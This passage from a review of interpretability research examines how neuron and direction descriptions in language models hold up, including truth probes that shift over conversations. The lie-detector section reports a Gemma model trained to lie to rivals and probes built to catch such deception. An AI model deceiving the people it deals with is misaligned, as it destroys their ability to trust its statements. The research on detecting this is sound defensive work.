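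Checking inactive inputs costs more because there are so many of them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the estimated cost of one large study with human raters from $108,000 to $720 by choosing more informative inputs and combining the ratings more efficiently. Cost is therefore no longer a strong reason to show raters only the top examples.

A neuron can score well as a detector of one feature while also responding to unrelated inputs, if those inputs are rare in the test set. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. Few random non-title tokens are headings, so the headings barely affected the score.

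Even the choice of examples within one collection matters. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this on SAE features in two language models. They used language models to describe the features and score the descriptions, as in the GPT-2 XL experiment, then repeated the process with a different random draw of examples from the same texts. For the score based on predicting activations, stable differences between features accounted for almost none of the variation between draws. Rewording the descriptions had much less effect than redrawing the examples.

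The average score over all features stayed fairly stable, but the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another only about as much as chance would predict. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it really is specialised. That explanation is much less plausible for two draws from the same texts.

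### Statistical guarantees for a neuron's description

Some tests measure stability directly. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for neurons tied to one person or thing by giving a language model several prompts about it. Each neuron's score is roughly the square of its average normalised activation, divided by the standard deviation. A neuron with an average of 2 scores 8 if its standard deviation is 0.5, but only 2 if its standard deviation is 2. Neurons that respond strongly and consistently score higher, but a neuron that also responds to something unrelated can still score highly.

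*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats the choice of a neuron's description as a statistical estimate. The paper defines a neuron as a function f that maps an input x to an activation f(x), and a concept as a function c that gives the probability that the concept is present in x. The similarity sim(f, c) measures how well the two match over all the inputs of interest. Since nobody can test them all, the analyst estimates the similarity on a sample and picks the concept ĉ with the highest estimate from a list C.

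Yan and colleagues compare this to machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches given labels, whereas the analyst searches for a label that matches a given part of a network. They can therefore adapt standard results about how far performance on a sample may differ from performance in general. If c* is the best concept on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

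sim(f, ĉ) ≥ sim(f, c*) − 2r.

In plain words, the chosen concept is at most 2r worse than the best one available. When the similarity is accuracy, the share of inputs on which neuron and concept agree, the margin is

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of inputs in the sample and |C| is the number of concepts on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023, so the chosen concept is at most 0.046 worse than the best. For IoU, only the inputs where the neuron is active or the concept is present count towards n. If there are 500 of these, r rises to about 0.10.

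Accuracy gives the tightest guarantee, but it can be a poor measure of a neuron's meaning. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a neuron is active on 5 per cent of inputs and a concept is present in 0.1 per cent. The two agree on 95 per cent of inputs, mostly because the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, but the concept is present in only 1.8 per cent of the inputs that activate the neuron. The five measures that passed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues include IoU but not accuracy.

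The guarantee also covers ĉ only in comparison with the other concepts on the list, so the best available description may still be poor. It assumes that the sample comes at random from the same distribution as the inputs of interest, so a large sample of Quora questions would guarantee nothing about neuron 221's behaviour on novels.

To measure stability, Yan and colleagues drew 100 new samples with replacement from the original one and chose a concept for the neuron each time. They did this for three image networks with two labelling methods: NetDissect, which compares activations with labelled image regions, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match neurons to words. The table gives the average share of runs that chose the most common concept and, in brackets, the average number of concepts needed to cover 90 per cent of runs.

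| Labelling method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% (3.11) | 51.2% (5.93) | 53.7% (5.61) |
| NetDissect | 79.2% (2.08) | 91.3% (1.34) | 27.8% (6.99) |

Neither method is always more stable, so the instability can't be a property of the neurons alone. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a label is right, since a method can produce the same wrong label every time. Some of the disagreement may be harmless if the labels are near-synonyms.

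Yan and colleagues also derive a probability that their set of likely concepts includes the right one. The derivation assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and beats every other concept by a fixed margin, which is close to assuming that the neuron has one meaning. The formula in the theorem differs from the one at the end of its proof, so the measured frequencies are safer to rely on than the stated probability.

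### What would justify "this neuron means one thing"

To show that a neuron's meaning holds across datasets, researchers first need to settle on a description of it before testing it. The description must then predict the neuron's weak, moderate and strong activations in datasets they didn't use to write it. Those datasets should include text that almost fits the description. For a French neuron, this would be Spanish and Italian text, and English text containing French names.

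The description also has to do better than descriptions the same procedure produces for random directions and for untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that common interpretability methods, even some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

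The French neuron meets part of this standard. It distinguishes French token by token, and ablating it mainly affects French. But it also responds to French names in other languages, so "French text, and words strongly associated with France" is a better description than "French text". The passages used to find it all came from parliamentary proceedings, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their similar styles and topics could have misled the probes. Testing on separate passages also can't establish whether a unit keeps its meaning throughout a conversation.

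Rare responses are the hardest to rule out. If a neuron doesn't respond to any of n randomly chosen non-French tokens, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it responds to fewer than about 3 in n non-French tokens overall. After three million tokens without a response, the neuron could still respond to one in a million, or thousands in a training set of billions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the neuron's top examples in collections where French should be scarce. Top examples are useful for finding counterexamples, and a single unrelated kind of input that reliably activates the neuron is enough to refute the claim that it responds only to French.

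## A factuality direction that reverses during a conversation

Analysts often turn to directions when single neurons are hard to interpret, because they can choose a direction to match a concept. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that such a direction can still be unstable. They fitted a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones, then had a language model process a conversation. By the end, the factual and non-factual answers to some questions had swapped positions along that direction. This change happens within a single text, whereas BERT's neuron 221 seemed to change its meaning between datasets.

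### Measuring factuality along a direction

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B-IT, a Google chat model with 27 billion parameters. Lampinen and colleagues prepared two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions cover basic science or the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The others concern the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", where qualia are subjective conscious experiences. The factual answer was "Yes" about as often as "No", so a direction that only distinguished the two words would not be mistaken for one that tracks factuality.

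They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its reply and once with "No", so that they could also study the answer the model wouldn't have chosen. They recorded the residual stream as the model processed that word, then fitted a logistic regression to 90 per cent of the generic questions. The regression gives each answer a score φ = w·h + b, where h is the residual-stream vector, w is the direction and b is a constant. A positive score classifies the answer as factual.

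The *margin* compares the scores of the two answers to each question and adds up the differences:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ is its factual answer and aᵢ⁻ is the other answer.

Suppose a set has two questions. Before a conversation, their factual answers score 2 and 1.5, and their non-factual answers score −1 and −0.5. The margin is 3 + 2 = 5. After the conversation, the factual answers score −1 and 1, and the non-factual answers score 2 and 0. The margin is now −3 + 1 = −2. A negative margin means that, on balance, the direction scores non-factual answers above factual ones, though here it still ranks the second question's answers correctly. Lowering all four scores by the same amount would not change the margin. This is useful because one of the conversations in the study pushed both kinds of answer towards the non-factual side.

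### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short prompt in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two sample questions follow with false answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun. The researchers had fitted the factuality direction without this prompt. At the start of the conversation, it cleanly separated true from false answers to held-out science questions. After the announcement, the separation shrank and then reversed. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed.

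One explanation is that these directions tracked the answer the model was supposed to give. Without a special prompt, that is also the true answer, so the two were the same in the fitting data. The researchers refitted the factuality direction on generic questions asked with and without the opposite-day prompt, and labelled the answers by their truth in both cases. The new direction kept factual answers on the factual side even when the prompt reversed the model's replies. The researchers used it in all later experiments.

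### What the conversations changed

Next, they replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One is a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both cases, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, despite the refit.

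The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

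The generic questions stayed stable partly because of how Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer. They picked the one where the direction worked best on held-out generic questions in several contexts, including the conversations. Factuality became reliably readable around layers 24 to 26, about a third of the way through the model. The choice of layer doesn't explain the contrast with the topic questions, because that contrast persisted through the later layers.

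The results were similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation and the researchers kept the user's side as close to the original as possible. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of context. Qwen3 14B, a model from another family, reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly without any context, too few to provide a reliable baseline for the longer tests.

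Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without truth labels by requiring opposite answers to get opposite scores. In 70 of 100 runs, it found a direction that correctly classified at least 90 per cent of held-out generic questions presented without context. After the conversations, these directions often classified the topic questions less accurately than chance, and sometimes even the generic ones.

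### A changed meaning or a changed assessment

Lampinen and colleagues kept the direction fixed, and the representations of the answers moved along it during the conversation. *Representations in Motion* (2026) summarises these results less precisely, saying that linear directions change over a conversation. The direction may have stopped meaning "factual" during the conversation. Or it may have meant something like "true for the role the model is now playing" all along, in which case the model's assessment of the answers changed.

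Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation based on roles. The results for generic questions support it, because someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. If the direction's meaning had changed across all topics, the answers to those questions should have moved too. A change limited to one topic would still fit the data.

Three further experiments support this. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The researchers also extended the chakras conversation with a request to review it for problems and a reply that criticised the earlier answers. This moved the margin for the topic questions part of the way back, but didn't make it positive again. Finally, they tested clearly fictional stories, which don't commit the narrator to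 their claims. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect on the direction, even though it was presented as the model's own writing. A story about a conscious language model had somewhat more effect, but still much less than the conversations.

The steering results are harder to explain by roles alone. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction to activations just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". Without a preceding conversation, pushing activations along this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely. If the direction had still meant "true for this role", the push should have kept favouring "Yes", as it did after the consciousness conversation.

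This is the best evidence in the study for a change of meaning, but it concerns a different direction, at a different token, from the direction whose margin reversed. A unit can also keep responding to the same thing while its effect varies, as with the door units in Bau's image generator. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the original factuality direction affects the model's answers and don't know what mechanism causes the reversal.

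### Evidence from other truth probes

Earlier work had found that truth directions depend on context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" before the claim that the children are wet. Premises generally changed the claim's score, which is consistent with the direction representing "true given this context". But unrelated premises often changed the score too, so the direction doesn't fit that description completely.

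Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came closer to separating truth from role. They had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed both answers after the same persona prompt and tested whether a probe still scored the assistant's true answer higher. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random true answer scores above a random false one. A probe that tracks factual truth should have an AUROC near 1, and one that tracks the persona's answers should have an AUROC near 0.

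On Gemma 3, a probe from earlier work by Zou and colleagues scored 0.201, so it mostly followed the persona. A new probe by von Klinski and colleagues scored 0.900. Its training data included questions the model had been told to answer incorrectly, much like the opposite-day prompt. The new probe did worst on a wizard from the Harry Potter books, at 0.693. At least in short exchanges, the model's activations still carry information about the true answer while the model plays a role that denies it.

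Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found that playing a role doesn't always reverse a truth probe's scores. They prompted models to play historical figures such as Darwin, then used the probe to score false claims those figures would have accepted. The prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on the probe's scores. The role did raise the scores of these claims somewhat relative to false claims the figure would have rejected.

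These results show that not every direction that separates true statements from false ones represents "true for this role". The direction Lampinen and colleagues used may still represent it. Their opposite-day examples separate the true answer from the answer the user asks for, but someone playing opposite day still knows the true answer, so what is true and what the role believes are the same throughout the data used to fit the direction.

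Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how misleading such a coincidence can be. In his game, a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. When the model talks to an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same. A probe fitted only to those conversations scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, in a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to them. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the true bit was still readable. (The prompt states the bit, so the probe may simply read a stored copy of it.)

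Von Klinski and colleagues' training examples don't separate truth from the role's view either, yet their probe mostly tracked the truth. When two labels coincide in the training data, we can't tell from those data which one the direction will track elsewhere. The two studies also differ in conversation length, the questions and the token at which they read the activations. Von Klinski and colleagues leave gradual role changes over long conversations to future work.

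Some evidence suggests that the relations between directions change with the role a model plays. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, constructed a liberal–conservative direction and a good–bad direction separately for each persona. In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, common words' positions along the two directions were almost uncorrelated (0.02). With a liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" tended to be nearer "good" (a correlation of 0.75), while with a conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" tended to be nearer "good" (0.79). Personas produced similar changes in seven other models, including Gemma 3 27B.

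This too has two explanations. The meaning of the good–bad direction may have changed, or it may have stayed the same while the model started to rate liberal things as good. That change in ratings alone would bring the two directions closer together.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would use long conversations in which the model takes on many roles that each get different generic facts wrong. Each answer would then have one label for whether it is true and another for whether the role would accept it. If the direction has always meant "true for this role", it should predict the role's view about equally well in every conversation without refitting. Steering along it, at a token where it affects the answer, should also make the model more likely to accept a claim, whatever the role. If the direction's meaning changes instead, the fixed direction should predict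 the role's view in some conversations but not others, and the effect of steering should also vary between conversations.

Researchers could also fit a new direction late in the conversation and measure its angle to the original one. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) similarly measures the angle between a statement's truth vectors with and without added context. A large angle alone wouldn't show a change of meaning, though. For one prompt, Jayabahu compared a newly fitted probe with one fitted under another prompt. Both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of conversations with rivals. Since the activations were identical, the difference came entirely from the probes. A new fit therefore needs examples in which the role's view differs from the truth.

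### Interpretability methods that ignore time

Before the conversation experiments, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Priors in Time* that common interpretability methods neglect how activations change over a text. They mainly criticised the sparse autoencoder, whose training objective sums a separate error and sparsity penalty for each token. This amounts to assuming that the features active at one token are statistically independent of those at the next, and that the number of features needed stays about the same throughout a text.

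Activations from two language models fit neither assumption. Their intrinsic dimension, a rough measure of how many concepts are needed to describe them, rose steadily through the text. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current activation. An SAE that keeps k features per token uses the same k throughout the text. Lubana and colleagues prove that if k is too small, the SAE may describe nearly identical activations with different sets of features. A gradual change in the model's state could then look like an abrupt switch.

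Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new. It assumes independence over time only for the new part. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a smaller change, adding a training term that encourages high-level features to stay active across neighbouring tokens.

However, a feature's activations can depend on each other over time while its meaning stays the same. For example, a feature for French that stays active through a French paragraph is highly predictable from one token to the next. Temporal methods might make a slowly changing state, such as the model's current role, easier to find. But neither training objective requires a feature to have the same meaning at the end of a conversation as at the beginning, so analysts would still have to test that separately.

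## What a language-model neuron reads and what it writes

Most of the experiments so far described a unit by the inputs that activate it. A neuron's weights determine which directions in the residual stream it responds to, or "reads", and which direction it adds to the stream, or "writes". Together, these directions define a small input-output mapping. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classified the neurons of 12 language models by comparing what each one reads with what it writes.

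### Three weight vectors

The MLP formula in the first section gives each neuron one vector of incoming weights and one of outgoing weights. Many newer models use a gated design with two incoming vectors. Noam Shazeer proposed several versions in 2020. The most common is SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. A SwiGLU neuron computes

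a = Swish(g) × u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_in · x.

Here x is the residual stream after rescaling, g is the gate value and u is the linear input. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the residual stream. The function Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) resembles ReLU in that it is close to z for large positive values and close to 0 for large negative ones, but it dips to about −0.28 in between.

With a gate value of 2, Swish gives about 1.76. A linear input of 3 then produces an activation of about 5.28, and a linear input of −3 produces about −5.28, so the neuron adds a multiple of w_out to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second. If the gate value is −0.5, Swish gives about −0.19, and a linear input of 3 produces about −0.57, a small activation of the opposite sign. With a gate value of −10, the same linear input has almost no effect. The effect of one input depends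 on the other, as with the staircase lamp in the first section.

According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a gated neuron's activation is usually near zero but sometimes strongly positive or strongly negative, with a positive gate value in both cases. The input direction that changes the activation fastest depends on its sign. When g and u are both 2, the activation rises fastest if x moves along w_in + w_gate, but when u is −2 instead, it changes fastest along w_in − w_gate.

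*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose positive and negative activations have unrelated meanings. Its activation is positive on code with comparison operators and on text about positive and negative quantities, reaching 2.76. It is negative on phrases about time, reaching −4.53 on a sentence that begins "Still, it wasn't until 1817". The gate vector responds to both "negative" and "until", and the sign of the linear input separates the two. The neuron is polysemantic, but its activation alone is enough for later layers to distinguish the two meanings. An analyst who collected only the highest activations would miss the phrases about time.

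Negative gate values are uncommon in most neurons, but they can matter. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that reversing the sign of the negative Swish outputs in a selected 2 per cent of neurons raised the model's perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between.) Reversing a value changes it twice as much as setting it to zero, so the result probably exaggerates how much the model relies on negative values. Still, an analyst can't safely treat Swish as ReLU.

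### Six classes of neuron

Gerstner and Schütze compare the three vectors by cosine similarity. They classify each neuron by the cosine between w_in and w_out and the cosine between w_gate and w_out. The sign of the second cosine has no meaning. Reversing both w_in and w_out flips that sign but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel.

A simplified version of their running example has a residual stream with only two coordinates. The first measures how strongly the model predicts a verb next, and the second how strongly it predicts the word "review". The gate reads the first coordinate and the linear input reads the second.

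If w_out is (0, 0.1), the state (2, 3) becomes (2, 3.53), and (2, −3) becomes (2, −3.53). This is *conditional enrichment*, because the neuron strengthens the "review" coordinate, whether positive or negative, provided the model predicts a verb. If w_out is (0, −0.1), the same states become (2, 2.47) and (2, −2.47), which is *conditional depletion*. If w_out is (0.1, 0), they become (2.53, 3) and (1.47, −3). The neuron changes the verb coordinate by an amount proportional to the "review" coordinate, which is *proportional change*.

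In plain enrichment and depletion, w_gate also lies close to the direction the neuron writes, so the gate adds no separate condition. An *orthogonal output* neuron writes a direction that neither incoming vector reads. The table gives the limits for each class and its share of the 352,256 neurons in the model OLMo-7B-0424.

| Class | Cosine of w_in and w_out | Cosine of w_gate and w_out, ignoring sign | Share of neurons |
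|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

A cosine of 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional residual stream nearly always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. The many conditional enrichment neurons are therefore a product of training.

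The boundaries between classes are much less firm. Gerstner and Schütze call their cutoff of 0.5 relatively permissive. Their example of an enrichment neuron has an absolute gate–output cosine of 0.505, and their example of a conditional depletion neuron has one of 0.499. A cutoff of 0.51 would move the first neuron into the conditional class, and a cutoff of 0.49 would move the second out of it. Many neurons in the orthogonal output class also belong to clusters whose typical w_in–w_out cosine is clearly above or below zero, so we can't conclude that over half of the neurons write something unrelated to what they read.

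Cosines close to 1 are rare too. Even an enrichment neuron usually adds something new but related to what it reads, for example by reading a direction for "Ireland" and writing one for "Dublin".

### Enrichment in earlier layers, depletion in the last ones

The 12 models come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families and have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. In all of them, the median cosine similarity between w_in and w_out is positive in the earlier layers and negative at the end.

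In Llama-3.2-3B, 25 per cent of neurons write a direction close to one they read, so they fall into one of the first five classes. The share rises to about 50 per cent in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 per cent of these neurons perform conditional enrichment. The late layers have comparatively few such neurons, and those often belong to the proportional change or depletion classes.

Some models depart from this pattern. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68 per cent of the first layer, almost none of the next few, and about 25 per cent of each of layers 11 to 17. OLMo-1B has unusually many conditional depletion neurons, peaking at 17 per cent in layer 9 of 16. The pattern may also depend on the gated design. A 2024 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT-2, which has no gates, the neurons Gerstner and Schütze would call depletion neurons mostly occur in earlier layers.

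Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the enrichment neurons help the model recall facts by adding related information about whatever the text mentions. The depletion neurons might then remove information that the model doesn't need for predicting the next token. This explanation fits earlier accounts of what happens at different depths in a transformer, but Gerstner and Schütze haven't tested it by ablating the neurons.

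### Two vectors that read one concept

Gerstner and Schütze also examined one neuron from each class in OLMo-7B. They multiplied each neuron's weight vectors by the model's *unembedding matrix*, which normally converts the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and looked at the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. They then searched 20 million tokens of training text for each neuron's strongest positive and negative activations.

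The enrichment neuron reads and writes "review". One of its strongest activations came at the end of an e-book description, before a section of reviews. The conditional enrichment neuron promotes "well" and was most active on "Oh". The conditional depletion neuron responds when the model predicts words such as "nowadays" but not yet "these". It then promotes "these", which makes sense because the text could continue with "these days".

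The orthogonal output neuron promotes "there" and was most active after "here or". Its gate and linear input vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.03, yet both respond to words like "here". Gerstner and Schütze call this *double checking*. Both vectors can respond to the same words because two perpendicular vectors can both be fairly close to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1).

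Double checking makes the neuron more selective. If both vectors are (1, 0), the neuron responds to every input with a positive first coordinate, half of the plane. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a strong gate and a positive linear input occur together only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive. The two vectors can also give different results for the same input. One neuron in layer 25, which is active on "Paris", has a gate and a linear input that both respond to cities. When the gate responds but the linear input doesn't indicate a city, the neuron promotes other readings, such as "Paris" meaning the French government.

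Gerstner and Schütze think double checking may explain why w_gate and w_in are close to perpendicular in most neurons. But two unrelated vectors would also be close to perpendicular in a space this large, so an analyst can't identify a double-checking neuron from the cosine alone and also has to look at what each vector responds to. Gerstner and Schütze chose their six main examples, all from the last few layers, partly because they expected these neurons to be interpretable. The examples therefore illustrate what the classes can look like, but they don't show how often a neuron is this clear.

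### Describing a unit by its inputs or by its outputs

The same distinction applies to written descriptions of features. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that is most active in sentences about business and competition, but promotes the concept of war in the model's output. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which is not clear from either fact alone.

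Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of describing a unit. In each case, GPT-4o mini wrote the description from different evidence:

- *Top examples* are the texts that activate the unit most, as in earlier experiments.
- *Vocabulary projection* multiplies the unit's output vector by the unembedding matrix and takes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.
- *Token change* sets the unit to a high activation on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

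They then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, another language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five. For the output test, the researchers steered the unit while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same for two random units. A judge model saw only the description and the three sets of text, and had a one-in-three chance of correctly guessing which set came from the described unit.

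The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed, for MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and for residual-stream SAE features in Gemma-2 2B.

| Unit | Evidence for the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama neurons | Top examples | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Llama neurons | Vocabulary projection | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Llama neurons | Token change | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| Gemma SAE features | Top examples | 56.6 | 49.2 |
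| Gemma SAE features | Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| Gemma SAE features | Token change | 44.7 | 54.9 |

For the Llama neurons, descriptions based on top examples did only slightly better than guessing on the output test. An accurate description of what activates a neuron may therefore reveal very little about how the neuron changes the text. Weaknesses in the test may explain part of the low score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it fairly noisy, and a single neuron's effect can be hard to notice in short texts. The steered texts also mix raised and lowered activations, which push a neuron's output in opposite directions. Vocabulary projection still did better under the same conditions, although it also failed more often than it passed.

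The input scores for neurons and SAE features aren't comparable. A neuron almost always has some non-zero activation, so a useless description should pass about half the time. An SAE feature is often exactly zero on all ten sentences, which is a tie and counts as a failure.

Output-based descriptions didn't always score higher on the output test. For residual-stream SAE features in Llama-3.1 8B, top examples scored 71.8, token change 72.0 and vocabulary projection only 64.2. Combining all three kinds of evidence was more reliable. For the Gemma features, the descriptions GPT-4o mini wrote from the combined evidence scored 66.6 on the input test and 64.9 on the output test, higher than any single method on either.

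Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the top-example and vocabulary-projection descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions matched for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with the war feature. For another 23, the vocabulary-projection description was a broader version of the top-example one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. A unit can thus respond consistently to one thing and promote something else, so there may be no single concept that it represents.

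*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gave each SAE feature an input score, for how well its most promoted tokens matched the inputs that activated it, and an output score, for how well those tokens matched its effect on generated text. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept.

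Output descriptions can also help researchers find a feature's inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" SAE features, which no text in a public dataset had activated, and wrote prompts from the tokens those features promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream features and 9 per cent of those from MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by one token, so the result shows that the features can become active, but not that ordinary text activates them.

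### What the weights leave out

Comparing weights takes less than a minute per model and covers every neuron. But the weights show only what a neuron would do with each possible input, not which inputs occur. Gerstner and Schütze's depletion neuron illustrates this difference.

This neuron concerns the word "again". Its gate and linear input vectors point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.72), so it activates positively only when the residual stream contains evidence both for and against "again". The neuron was often positive in real text, even though this combination sounds rare. The positive activations typically occurred at punctuation where the next word was "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron suppresses "again" there because the model might otherwise confuse it with those words.

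The same neuron can also do the opposite of what its class suggests. After the word "once", the model weakly predicts "again". The gate value is then slightly negative and the linear input is positive, so the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "again", even though the same mapping suppresses the word in the other context. Running the model on text revealed this behaviour, as well as the French neuron's response to French names in other languages.

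A neuron's weights also don't show how later layers use what it writes. Vocabulary projection treats the output vector as if it went straight to the final token scores. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the model, but a neuron in an early layer mostly affects the output through the layers that follow. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that vocabulary projection did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved in later ones.

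The approximation can fail even in the last layer. Two neurons in the last layer of OLMo-7B-0424 write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to near zero, so a list of their most promoted tokens would be meaningless. They still affect the output by changing the length of the residual stream just before the final rescaling step. This spreads the model's probability over more tokens or concentrates it on fewer, but barely changes the tokens' ranking. To find such effects, researchers have to intervene on the neuron or trace its connections to the rest of the network.

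## Joshua Clancy's proposal to define representation by mappings

Gerstner and Schütze treated each whole neuron as one mapping, but a neuron didn't always have a single role. Their "again" neuron suppressed that word in some contexts and promoted it in others. Joshua Clancy, an independent researcher, argues in a theoretical paper that meanings belong to input-output mappings of any size. He proposes that analysts stop treating the neuron as the default boundary of a mapping.

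Clancy reports no experiments. He reasons from general assumptions about learning, mainly that training makes the parts of a network specialise, as firms do in an economy. His proposal matters for the choice of unit because it addresses when separate routes into a neuron carry separate meanings, a question that PURE left open.

### A frame around any set of parameters

Clancy's unit of analysis is the *inout*, which is any set of parameters that produces a learned mapping from inputs to an output. He compares it to a box that an analyst can enlarge, shrink and move around the network to select which parameters to study.

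Inouts can nest. A neuron is an inout, as is the layer that contains it, and the whole network is the largest inout. A *sub-neural inout* consists of some of a neuron's incoming weights together with its bias. The smallest inout, a *base inout*, has one input, one weight and one bias, and its input must be able to activate the neuron by itself under common training conditions. Clancy also counts proteins, cells and organs as inouts.

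The definition covers DUNE's subunits. It also covers parameter components, the pieces into which some newer methods split a network's weights. PURE's virtual neurons don't quite fit, because they are clusters of contributions rather than sets of parameters. Clancy advises against only frames that enclose two unrelated pathways.

One of Clancy's frames runs from the network's input to a chosen neuron's output, and another runs from that neuron's input to the network's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two roughly corresponding ways of describing a unit, by what activates it and by how it affects the text the model produces.

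Clancy starts from evidence that networks can represent more features than they have neurons. He infers that something smaller than a neuron can detect a feature, but this doesn't follow directly. When two neurons store three features 120 degrees apart, two of the features are directions across both neurons, so their units are larger than a neuron. Superposition is a good reason to look for units other than the neuron, but those units could be smaller or larger, and Clancy's frame allows both.

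### Two meanings inside one neuron

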